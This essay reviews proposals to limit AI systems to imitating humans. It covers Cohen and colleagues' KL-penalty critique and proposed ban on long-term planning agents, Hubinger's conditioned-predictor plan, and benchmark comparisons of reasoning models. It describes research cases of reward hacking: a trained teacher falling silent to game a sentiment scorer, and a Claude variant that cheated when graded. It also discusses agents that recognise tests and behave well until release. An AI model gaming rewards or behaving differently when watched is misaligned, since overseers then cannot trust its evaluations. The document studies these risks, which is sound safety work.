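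Suppose a tutoring chatbot's base model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving an empty reply at the start of a conversation. After one empty reply, it has a 99% chance of giving another at each later turn, because it has learned that patterns tend to continue. If a reinforcement-trained version always stays silent, its first empty reply adds log(1,000) = 6.9 nats of KL divergence from the base model. Each later one adds only about 0.01 nats, so 100 more bring the total to about 7.9 nats. A limit of 10 nats would therefore allow the tutor to stay silent throughout, though hardly any human tutor would do that.

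The penalty fails here because it measures distance from an imperfect copy of a person. Suppose the copy matches a human except that 0.5% of the time it takes an action the human never would. It is a very good copy, since KL(human‖copy) is only 0.005 nats. A trained system that behaves exactly like the copy receives no penalty, yet KL(system‖human) is infinite.

Better imitation may not solve this. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Each program has a near-copy that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then pursues reward as well as it can. The near-copy needs a little extra code to describe the event, the reward and a target score.

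If describing the twin takes 20 more bits than describing the original, the twin gets about a millionth of the original's weight. Past data can't lower that weight, because the two differ only after an event that hasn't happened yet. Once the event happens, a reinforcement learner can adopt the twin's behaviour while diverging from the imitator by about 14 nats in total, however long that behaviour continues. Training the imitator on more human data barely helps, because simple new events run out extremely slowly. Developers of self-driving cars face this problem in practice, since the cars keep meeting new road conditions even after training on enormous datasets.

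No one can build the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with a real one. They used the base model of Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, to play a student. A second system, built on the same model, played the teacher and was trained by reinforcement learning to make the student's replies sound positive. A small program scored the sentiment of each reply from 0 to 1. Each conversation ran for 256 tokens, and the researchers capped the teacher's total divergence from the base model at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

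With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then gave empty replies too, which the scoring program scored as a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used almost its whole budget moving towards empty replies, with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model used as the judge, rated the untrained base model above the 10-nat teacher in about 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat teacher in about 89%.

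A model that always does something the base model does one time in 22,026 diverges from the base model by 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher in even 1 in 22,000 of the training conversations kept answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They conclude that the trained teacher had probably moved further from real people than its divergence budget implied. Longer conversations lowered the average divergence per token, but empty replies stayed about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20.

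The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that reinforcement learning can produce a simple, unlikely behaviour and maintain it with only a small penalty for departing from the base model. But a silent teacher is not dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their systems were too weak to test whether the best ways of earning reward are also simple. They used a crude reward, one base model and only seven training runs, one of which they discarded because the teacher had learned too little.

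They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The developer would limit the system's divergence from the cautious imitator of the 2022 paper, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human assigns it. If one of those models is correct, the cautious imitator never overestimates how likely the human is to take an action, so a system that stays within the limit relative to the imitator also stays within it relative to the human.

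In the tutoring example, one plausible model of the tutor might assign a probability of one in a billion to a first empty reply. Starting the silence would then use 20.7 nats, so a system with a budget of 10 couldn't do it every time. If a plausible model assigned it zero probability, the system could never do it. When no action fits within the budget, the system would ask a human.

This system would no longer be imitation-only, since it learns from reward. As with the cautious imitator, nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several models trained side by side might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

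### Competitiveness and the proposed ban

Cohen and colleagues write that they have "no roadmap to A+ performance" for reinforcement learning under the new rule, but they expect it to lead to "decently-superhuman" systems that avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper doesn't estimate how much capability a developer would lose by relying on pure imitation, or discuss whether a company could accept that loss.

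In the podcast interview, Cohen said that language models trained on human feedback are technically reinforcement learners, but that their strength comes from imitating human text. He said this before most of the gains from reasoning models. If it were still true, models trained without reinforcement learning would be only slightly less capable.

Cohen also suggested that imitations of people could supervise other imitations, which would amount to "an organization of humans". This might recover some of the lost capability. Hubinger and colleagues similarly proposed predicting groups of experts. Cohen described another safe design, a reinforcement learner sealed in a room with its user, but granted that it couldn't interact quickly with the economy. The interviewer, Jakub Kraus, replied that businesses would by default build systems without that constraint.

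Cohen's answer to that pressure is to change the law. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) focus on long-term planning agents, which are systems designed to choose the plan they expect to best serve a goal over a long period. Reinforcement learners trained on long tasks are the main example. They propose that "developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

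The authors want a ban because they don't think developers can test such agents safely. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, a developer would have to give it a real opportunity to escape. A fake opportunity stops working once an agent is clever enough to recognise the test and behave well until it is released. Cohen warned in the interview that years of successful tests on weaker agents would be no evidence of how the first agent to recognise the tests would behave after release.

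In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen described how the ban might work. Legislators would write the definition into law and use rough proxies for capability, such as the amount of computation used in training. Systems that are "basically like pure human imitations" would be exempt. Cohen and Hutter likewise ask regulators not to treat imitators the same as long-term planners, since heavy rules on the safer systems could stall efforts to restrict the dangerous ones.

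Under such a ban, a company that chose not to build the forbidden agents would no longer lose customers to a domestic rival that did. To address foreign rivals, Cohen suggests treaties with verification, or restrictions on other countries' access to the necessary hardware. He accepts that the ban would also block some harmless systems and may not be politically possible yet. More transparency about companies' safety tests could come first.

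But the ban wouldn't necessarily protect an imitation-only developer from competition. It covers long-term planners above some level of capability, while much outcome-based training rewards a model for solving one mathematics problem or passing one set of tests. If regulators didn't count models trained this way as long-term planners, rivals could keep selling reasoning models, and the developer would still be at a disadvantage.

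A line drawn by training computation also might not separate an imitator from a reinforcement learner, because both can start from the same expensive base model. Regulators would need to know what a company did after pretraining as well as how much computation it used. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes instead judging agents by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own. That measure is closer to what Cohen and his co-authors fear, but regulators might be able to apply it only after a company had built the agent.

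## Hubinger and colleagues' plan to use predictors of humans

Cohen and Hutter leave open how much capability a developer would lose by relying on imitation. Evan Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, and four colleagues devoted a chapter of *Conditioning Predictive Models* to that question. Their plan keeps standard language-model pretraining but changes what people ask the model to predict.

Hubinger and colleagues treat a prompt as evidence about what kind of document it begins and who wrote it. A model has to infer both, because they affect the next word. Someone who chooses the prompt carefully can therefore choose whose writing the model predicts. They call this conditioning, and they want to use it to predict the most useful things that people could produce.

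Hubinger and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is no single solution, which is roughly what a real page with that title would contain. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the same heading (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's research group), the model wrote an introduction saying that the report presented a full solution.

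The introduction referred to principles and strategies but didn't describe any, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether such a text is the model's best attempt. The bigger problem for an imitation-only developer is that OpenAI had already trained this version of GPT-3.5 with human feedback, and the ARC heading did not seem to work on the plain base model. So the demonstration depended on training that the developer would have given up.

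Better prompts might help. For example, a developer could label every training document with its true date and web address, then prompt the model for a post on a particular research forum in 2050. But the models of 2023 seemed to treat text from the future as fiction. A model that can only predict present-day text will only produce work that somebody could plausibly write now, and Hubinger and colleagues say this makes the approach less competitive.

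### Why the plan excludes AI authors

Hubinger and colleagues plan to have the model predict only people, never other AI systems, and they explain why with chess. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game most likely came from an exceptional human player, but by 2022 it most likely came from a computer. As AI improves, a good predictor given a prompt that calls for outstanding research will likewise assign a high probability to an AI author. If it predicts that the author might be a hostile AI trying to manipulate its readers, it will output what such an AI would write, and even a crude guess at that could be dangerous.

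This limits how much a developer can safely ask for, because the less likely people are to produce a document, the less likely the model is to be predicting a person. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hostile superintelligence already existing and faking whatever document the prompt describes. If people had a 1 in 100 chance of producing the document, it is about ten times as likely to be human-written as faked. If they had only a 1 in 100,000 chance, it is about a hundred times as likely to be faked.

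Hubinger and colleagues suggest prompts that describe a world where nobody could have built such an AI, for example because a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. But these events are also improbable, and a superintelligence that already exists could fake news reports of them. No prompt about the future can reduce the risk below the probability the model assigns to such an AI already existing.

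Later work supports part of this worry. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data that differed only in what it said about AI systems. Ordinary text about AI made the models less aligned when a prompt told them that they were AI assistants. Extra text about well-behaved AI made them more aligned, and the improvement lasted through later training. This suggests that changing what a model reads about AI could be a less drastic remedy than banning AI characters. But the models were small, and the experiment didn't test whether they would imitate a superintelligence.

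### The "max human" level

Hubinger and colleagues put the limit for a model that predicts only human authors much higher than the level of the people in the training data. They think a developer could safely use such a model for any task that some group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. They call this the "max human" level.

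Unlike an ordinary imitator, a predictor can predict what people who don't exist would write. A clone of today's programmers solves the substring problem as often as they do. A predictor could be asked what a team of the best programmers would submit after a month of uninterrupted work, even if no such team has ever tried. Its answer could be better than anything in its training data and still be something people could have written.

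Even a modest version of the plan might be useful. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that imitates one researcher on days when the researcher is well rested and in a good mood. Because a researcher's best days are much better than their worst, a model that always worked as the researcher does on good days could be more useful than the actual person.

Hubinger and colleagues thought the max human level would be enough because the method only has to work for one step. They hoped that the first language models able to transform the world would have abilities below that level. Developers could then use those models to work out how to align the next ones, which would be above it. Hubinger and colleagues say plainly that the method doesn't work for arbitrarily capable systems.

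The safety rules make it hard to get five years of work from a predictor. A long research project builds on itself, so the obvious method is to feed each year's output back in as the start of the next. But a year of research that appears overnight is very strange, and a good predictor would assign more probability to an AI having produced it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer many short predictions run in parallel. That suits work that divides into independent pieces, but it is a poor substitute for a team that spends five years on one hard problem. The max human level limits what a developer may ask for, and the developer could probably get a good deal less in practice.

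Developers have since begun to use AI for alignment research, though not by predicting people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in other models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip and kept improving its scores. The best agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help.

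The experiment weakens the argument that developers need simulated people for this job, at least for the easier part of it. But it doesn't show that the 2023 plan would have done worse, because eight hours of one person's work is far below the maximum human level, and nobody gave the same task to a predictor of humans. The experiment also covered only faults that a benchmark can measure.

Hubinger still favours handing alignment research to AI. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) he calls it "a very good plan" to go as far as possible and then use whatever model exists as an automated researcher. He no longer specifies that the model should predict humans. He also warns that the automated researcher has to be aligned, that people will probably still have to do much of the work, and that a developer in a race may run out of time. In September 2026 he wrote that Anthropic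 did not yet have a plan that would solve alignment for superintelligence, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*. The 2023 paper did not offer one either. The second half of its plan, in which human-level help leads to a method for stronger systems, is therefore still only a hope.

### Two cases for fine-tuning

The chapter on competitiveness keeps Hubinger's 2020 division between how hard a system is to build and what it can do.

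Hubinger and colleagues begin their discussion of how to build a predictor with two observations about the language models of early 2023. Developers spent the vast majority of their training compute on pretraining, and fine-tuning seemed to direct abilities the model already had rather than add new ones. Hubinger and colleagues then consider what fine-tuning might do to a predictor.

In the favourable case, a fine-tuned model is still a predictor, and the fine-tuning works like a very long prompt specifying which author to predict. The plan is then a variation on what every leading company already does, so it should take little extra work beyond choosing the prompts carefully. Training a model to predict a human researcher might even be simpler than training it to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

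In the unfavourable case, fine-tuning turns the predictor into something else, perhaps an agent that pursues reward. The developer would have to stop or substantially change the fine-tuning, and could fall behind rivals. None of the paper's safety methods would work on the rivals' models.

Hubinger and colleagues thought the favourable case plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. A predictor of people needs machinery for modelling how people pursue goals, and reinforcement learning might use that machinery to choose the model's own outputs and discard the rest of the predictor. Or the exact character that earns high reward might be more complicated to specify than an agent that works out for itself what will be rewarded, so training might produce that agent instead.

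They took some comfort from a theorem by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the base model. If training fully succeeds,

new probability of an answer ∝ base model's probability × e^(reward/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With λ = 1, the trained model solves it 2.7% of the time, and with λ = 0.2, about 60%. As λ approaches zero, the model behaves as if somebody had told it for certain that its answer is correct. Every answer it gives is still one that the base model could have given, and the correct answers keep their relative frequencies. On this account outcome-based training is itself a form of conditioning.

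Real training only loosely resembles this. The theorem requires a fixed base model, but DeepSeek kept updating its reference copy. Cohen and colleagues argue that even a fixed base model may offer little protection.

### What happened to the assumptions

In a footnote to the favourable case, Hubinger and colleagues write that if a new paradigm displaced pretraining plus fine-tuning, "all bets are off". Strictly speaking, none has, since developers of reasoning models still start from a pretrained predictor and fine-tune it. But the plan's assumption about what fine-tuning does has failed. Outcome-based training alone produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero's leap in mathematics, and OpenAI's o1 showed a large gain from similar methods. One can still argue that the base model had the ability in some form, since a model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward, but this makes little difference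 to a customer who wants the problem solved on the first attempt.

The safety half of the argument has held up better. In 2023 Hubinger thought that a purely predictive objective should produce a predictor rather than an agent with its own goals. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he writes that this has stayed true through substantial scaling, and he lowers his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone will create a catastrophic problem from 5–10% to 1–5%. He worries more about large amounts of outcome-based training on tasks that require influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. In early 2024 he gave that a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. If he is right, the most economically valuable kind of training is also the most likely to destroy the properties that made predictors attractive.

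Hubinger thinks a small amount of reinforcement learning just pulls out a character the base model could already play, and that developers were still largely using such small amounts in late 2025. Anthropic has discussed a similar idea, the persona selection model, in which later training biases the model towards always playing one character. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is critical but concedes that the idea explains many observations.

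A 2026 experiment gives the plan mixed support. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on many badly designed, automatically graded tasks. The model learned to cheat when it was being graded, but otherwise refused harmful requests about as reliably as the normal model. One would expect a predictor that responds to its circumstances to vary its behaviour in this way. But the researchers could also get the model to accept harmful requests by telling it that they would grade the result. A developer who relies on conditioning has to know which situations produce which behaviour, and here the trigger was a side effect of training rather than something anyone wrote into a prompt.

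### The cost of predicting only people

Hubinger and colleagues assume that powerful AI systems will be language models. To stay competitive, a careful developer then needs only to get as much out of a language model as anyone else can. They discuss how their rules might prevent this.

One rule of the plan forbids asking the model for anything beyond what the most capable humans can do. Hubinger and colleagues accept this limit because the plan only has to work until the next generation of systems.

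A less obvious problem is that an accurate prediction of a human assistant will claim to be human. Users would find this confusing, and the draft of the European Union's AI Act at the time included a ban on undisclosed impersonation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest predicting a human who is pretending to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answers so that they come from an AI. Either would probably work for a customer-service product. But the plan is meant to avoid predicting unlikely authors, such as a brilliant human who answers thousands of questions at once while posing as a machine.

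The plan also rules out turning the model into an agent, though a model that predicts people can still predict their long-term plans. However, an agent may use its capacity more efficiently. A model predicting the substring solution has to guess whether the programmer named a variable "count" or "cnt", and training penalises it for guessing wrong, whereas a model trained on test results can ignore the name. Hubinger and colleagues reply that such details are easy to learn, so they take up a shrinking share of a model's capacity as it grows, and that a prompt specifying the style removes much of the guesswork. Both replies are reasonable, but they don't measure how much capacity these details use.

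They were more worried about step-by-step reasoning, which they expected any competitive system to need. Writing out steps makes a predictor more likely to imitate a careful author than a careless one. It also splits a hard prediction into easier ones, which gives the model more computation to work with. A predictor can get both benefits while imitating only human authors.

A predictor of humans uses written notes as a person would, but the most useful notes for a language model may be ones that no person would take. Mathematicians skip the steps that are easy for them, and different steps are easy for the model. It might recall an obscure theorem at once and then get a long multiplication wrong because it didn't work it out digit by digit. It can also write thousands of words of false starts, which few people would do and fewer would publish.

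Hubinger and colleagues call this "a serious problem" and offer two partial answers. A developer could have the model predict people whose strengths and weaknesses resemble its own, or people whose explicit task is to break a problem into pieces that suit an AI. The first option raises the probability the model assigns to its "human" being an AI. The second implies that AIs exist in the world the model is predicting, which the plan is meant to avoid.

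Reasoning models later gained an advantage by avoiding this weakness. Outcome-based training rewards whatever notes lead the particular model to the right answer, whether or not they resemble a human's. DeepSeek's model performed slightly worse when it was made to reason in one language, which suggests that making reasoning look human can reduce performance. Hubinger and colleagues identified this problem almost two years before o1. They thought careful prompting could reduce the disadvantage, but rival developers found a way to remove it through training.

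A developer that trains models only to predict humans could pay people to write out their reasoning in unusual detail, including every check and dead end, and fine-tune on that. This would fill in the steps that published solutions leave out, but the writers would still be guessing which steps a language model needs spelled out.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

One objection to the plan is that even if all of this works, and a company has a predictor that can do what the best teams of people can do, the company can easily turn it into something else.

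An agent that chooses actions by their consequences needs a way to propose actions, a way to predict what each would lead to and a way to score the results. The predictor supplies the second, which is the hardest. For example, a short program could run an online shop by asking the model each day for twenty possible price changes, asking it to predict next month's accounts under each, and making the change with the highest predicted profit. This takes no further training, and the program's choices are no longer predictions of what a human shopkeeper would do.

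Hubinger and colleagues write that it may be enough to train a model to choose actions by predicting their results and whether a human would approve of those results. They explain that this is unsafe because a predictor forecasts what observers will see, so a plan that only makes things look good on camera scores as well as one that makes them good. They also expected powerful predictors to shorten the time until other companies built advanced agents.

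Outcome-based training is another way to make the conversion, and probably the one a company would choose, because it already has the software and staff for it. Both kinds of system start from the same base model, so a company that trains a first-rate predictor of humans has already done most of what it takes to build a reasoning model that competes with that predictor. The company would have to keep choosing not to do the outcome-based training, and so would anyone else who obtained the weights.

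Hubinger and colleagues argue that the leading developer should use its predictor quickly and safely to do something that lowers the danger for everyone, such as producing alignment research or persuading rivals to slow down. They call this one of the largest difficulties with the approach. They expect other companies to copy the leader's way of training, since it has been shown to work, but not its caution, because a reckless prompt takes almost no effort to try. For example, a curious employee could do damage by asking the predictor what share prices will be on the day they plan to retire.

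Hubinger and colleagues use a model of the risks by Lucassen and colleagues, in which asking the predictor for too little capability leaves time for a less careful company to cause a disaster first, and asking for too much raises the chance that the predictor imitates a hostile AI. When the paper appeared, a careful developer could hope to find a safe range between the two, because its rivals were using similar models in similar ways. Reasoning models narrow the safe range, since rivals can now get more capability from the same base model.

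The careful developer could try to catch up by training a larger predictor. Shen and colleagues' chess results suggest that a rival would gain at least as much from a base model of the same size. The larger predictor would also be more dangerous, because it would be better at imitating a hostile AI and would make a stronger agent if anyone converted it into one. If a smaller model with some reinforcement learning can already do the alignment research, waiting for a larger pure predictor may not be safer. The plan made most sense when prediction was also the quickest route to useful AI, which stopped being true less than two years after the paper came out.

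## GPT-4o, o1 and the size of the capability gap

Pure prediction lost its lead in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first reasoning model. Its likely predecessor was GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time. o1 probably needed little extra training compute, so the difference between the two models' scores gives a rough idea of what outcome-based training adds. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports these results:

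| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile of human competitors) | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

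o1's gains over GPT-4o vary widely. It solved eight times as many AIME problems, but scored only about 3 points higher on MMLU, where GPT-4o already did well. Even within GPQA, the physics score rose from 59.5% to 92.8%, while the biology score rose only from 61.6% to 69.2%. This is probably because many physics questions require a chain of calculations, while a biology question may depend on a fact the model either knows or doesn't.

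OpenAI also recruited people with PhDs to answer the GPQA questions, and o1 scored higher than they did. If an imitator can't outperform the people it imitates, even a perfect imitator of those experts would have scored below o1. OpenAI cautions that the result shows o1 is better at some problems a PhD should be able to solve, not that it is more capable than a PhD in general.

Extra attempts did little for GPT-4o. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each AIME question, GPT-4o's score rose only to 13.4%, while o1's rose to 83.3%. If a model usually gets a problem wrong, its most common answer will usually be wrong too. A reliable checker would help GPT-4o more than taking the most common answer does, but it would also help reasoning models. OpenAI gave a version of o1 extra programming training and tested it on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics.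 It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, about the middle of the human field, and 362 with 10,000, above the gold-medal threshold.

Human trainers compared anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o. They strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but didn't prefer it for some language tasks.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured the compute-equivalent gain of a new method, which is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to improve performance by the same amount. This helps a developer judge how hard it would be to match a rise from 50.6% to 77.3% by other means, which the scores alone don't show.

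Davidson and colleagues reviewed methods that developers apply after pretraining, such as giving a model a web browser, writing better prompts or choosing the best of several answers. Most improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. An imitation-only developer could use many of these methods, because they don't require training with rewards.

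In 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated the gain from reasoning models. They worked as follows:

1. They collected the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for any amount of pretraining compute.
3. They chose an ordinary model and its reasoning counterpart, such as GPT-4o and o1-high, which is o1 at its highest reasoning setting.
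4. They used the curve to find C*, the pretraining compute at which an ordinary model would match the reasoning model's score.
5. They divided C* by C₀, the compute that the ordinary model actually used.

compute-equivalent gain = C* / C₀

For GPT-4o and o1-high on GPQA Diamond, the answer was about 9. OpenAI's published scores can illustrate the arithmetic. An S-shaped curve becomes a straight line when the score is converted into log-odds:

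log(score / (1 − score)) = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

GPT-4o's 50.6% corresponds to log-odds of 0.02 and o1's 77.3% to 1.23, a difference of about 1.20. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.26 to the log-odds (b = 1.26), closing the gap takes 1.20 / 1.26 = 0.95 tenfold increases, or about 9 times as much compute (10^0.95).

GPT-4o would therefore have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1-high on this test. That is roughly a year and a half of growth if the compute in leading training runs increases fourfold each year, as Epoch AI has estimated. By contrast, Epoch thinks the reasoning models it studied used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. In 2020 Hubinger expected that avoiding reinforcement learning might make a system cheaper to build. For the first reasoning models, avoiding it would have saved very little compute, and matching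 its gains through pretraining would have taken far more compute than was saved.

Ho and Berg got broadly similar results, on the order of 10, for MATH's hardest problems and a mock version of AIME. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that 3.7 is essentially 3.5 with reasoning training. These estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. At its longest reasoning setting, Claude 3.7 gained four times as much on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond, so a single figure of nine or ten leaves out a lot of variation between tests.

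They call the estimates highly uncertain. They fitted each curve to few models, some models may have seen the test questions in training, and OpenAI and Anthropic haven't confirmed which models their reasoning models were built on. General improvements in pretraining may also have distorted the curve, and if so, the estimated gain is probably too small. A very large compute-equivalent gain also describes a training run that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text.

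GPT-4o is also not an imitation-only system, because OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as supervised fine-tuning. Both models behind the factor of nine therefore learned from rewards, though only o1 had large-scale training on solving problems. If human feedback raised GPT-4o's scores on science questions, a pure imitator with the same pretraining would have been further behind o1. If it mainly changed GPT-4o's tone and willingness to follow instructions, the factor is about right for a pure imitator too.

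### Training and longer reasoning

Reasoning models do better partly because they write much more before they answer. Even with its "extended thinking" mode off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning it on increases the output another 10 to 20 times. Ho and Berg estimated that reasoning training and longer reasoning contributed about equally to the compute-equivalent gain.

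In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford separated the benefit of training from the benefit of longer answers more carefully. He plotted the score of each Claude 3.7 setting against the number of tokens it used, drew a line through the points, and measured how far Claude 3.5 fell below it. That distance is the benefit of training when both models write equally long answers, and the rest of the gain comes from writing more.

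On MATH's hardest problems, training added 6 points with reasoning length held equal, and longer reasoning added another 28, or 82% of the total gain. On GPQA Diamond, training added 9 points and longer reasoning added 15 (63% of the gain). On the mock AIME, training added 4 points and longer reasoning added 45 (92%). Ord says training's share would be even smaller if the base model of Claude 3.7 was better than Claude 3.5.

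An imitation-only developer can't recover the larger share of the gain by telling its model to write more. Ord thinks reinforcement learning taught Claude to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. Without that training, the extra tokens may be repetition or elaboration of a mistake. The developer loses both parts of the gain unless it finds another way to teach long reasoning.

The split matters more for cost, because longer reasoning makes each answer up to 30 times as expensive, and the developer pays that every time someone uses the model. A company that wants to sort a million customer emails may not be willing to pay it. By Ord's figures, the ordinary model is only 4 to 9 points behind when both models have to answer briefly, and a lower price or a better safety record might offset that. A company that needs one difficult proof will pay for the long answer, so the whole gap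 matters to it.

DeepSeek's training run also shows how much the length of the reasoning matters. The company first limited R1-Zero's attempts to 32,768 tokens, then raised the limit to 65,536 after step 8,200. Guo and colleagues report that both the length of its answers and its scores then jumped.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and GPT-4.5

R1-Zero shows the effect of outcome-based training more clearly than o1 does, because DeepSeek states exactly which model it started from. That training is the only difference between R1-Zero and its base model, so newer data or a better network can't explain the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME. When Guo and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers, the score reached 86.7%. By the end of training, R1-Zero also scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as o1, and had a higher Codeforces rating than about 80% of human competitors.

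The rise still probably overstates how far a well-tuned imitator would trail, because the base model had no supervised fine-tuning. Epoch AI also couldn't convert the rise into a compute-equivalent gain, because DeepSeek has released too few models to fit a curve.

R1-Zero was also a poor assistant. It scored 46.6% on a test of following precise instructions, while the finished DeepSeek-R1, which also had supervised fine-tuning and rewards for helpfulness, scored 83.3%. On Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code, R1-Zero scored 12.2% and the finished model 53.3%. Outcome-based training on mathematics and coding puzzles taught R1-Zero to solve problems but left it poor at following users' instructions. Imitating good examples helps with following instructions, so a developer that relies only on imitation should be at the least disadvantage in the areas where R1-Zero was weakest.

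The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero's successor, was cheap by the standards of large models. Epoch AI estimates that it cost about $1 million and took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain the base model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra has similar benchmark scores, and its reinforcement learning took less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its original base model, but Nvidia had first trained it on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains.

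OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a large bet on pretraining. The company put much more compute and data into learning to predict text, and didn't train the model to write out long reasoning before answering. Its scores show how much of the gap a developer can close this way. The table takes them from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) and adds the o1 scores given above and the scores that the technology site Beebom reported for o3, OpenAI's next large reasoning model:

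| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53.6% | 71.4% | 77.3% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | 74.4% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | – | 69.1% |

GPT-4.5 closed three-quarters of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 on GPQA Diamond, and about two-fifths of it on AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, it closed less than a fifth of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. More pretraining helped most with science questions that depend on broad knowledge, and much less with long calculations and programming, where a single mistake can spoil the result.

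GPT-4.5 beat the reasoning models on some tests. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it answered 62.5% correctly, compared with 47% for o1 and 15% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Data Phoenix reports that GPT-4.5 gave false answers 37.1% of the time, compared with 44% for o1. On SWE-Lancer, a test made up of paid freelance programming jobs, GPT-4.5 completed 32.6% and o3-mini 10.8%. That suggests a broad model can be more useful for ordinary paid work than one that excels at mathematics, though o3-mini is much smaller and o1 would have been a fairer comparison. OpenAI also found that its testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in about 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question.

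GPT-4.5 was expensive to use. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists its launch price as $150 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1 and $10 for GPT-4o. An answer from o1 would therefore cost more than one from GPT-4.5 only if it used over two and a half times as many output tokens, which it often would on a hard problem. But o1 was also more likely to solve it. OpenAI wasn't sure it would keep offering GPT-4.5 to outside developers, and within two months it was replacing the model with GPT-4.1, which cost $8 per million output tokens.

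*OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* suggested that GPT-4.5 might be the company's last non-reasoning model, but OpenAI soon released another, GPT-4.1. OpenAI had already stopped treating pretraining as an alternative to reasoning. Its GPT-4.5 announcement describes the two as complementary and calls models like GPT-4.5 a stronger foundation for reasoning. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments also suggest that pretraining and reasoning are complementary.

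Like GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 was not trained only to imitate humans. OpenAI trained it with supervised fine-tuning, human feedback and data derived from smaller models. It is therefore only a proxy for a system built with a great deal of pretraining and no outcome rewards, and it probably performs better than such a system would.

### Whether reinforcement learning will keep widening the gap

The scores from 2024 and 2025 came from the first rounds of large-scale reinforcement learning on language models. A developer considering imitation also has to know whether rivals using reinforcement learning will keep widening the gap. In October 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that this would soon become much harder.

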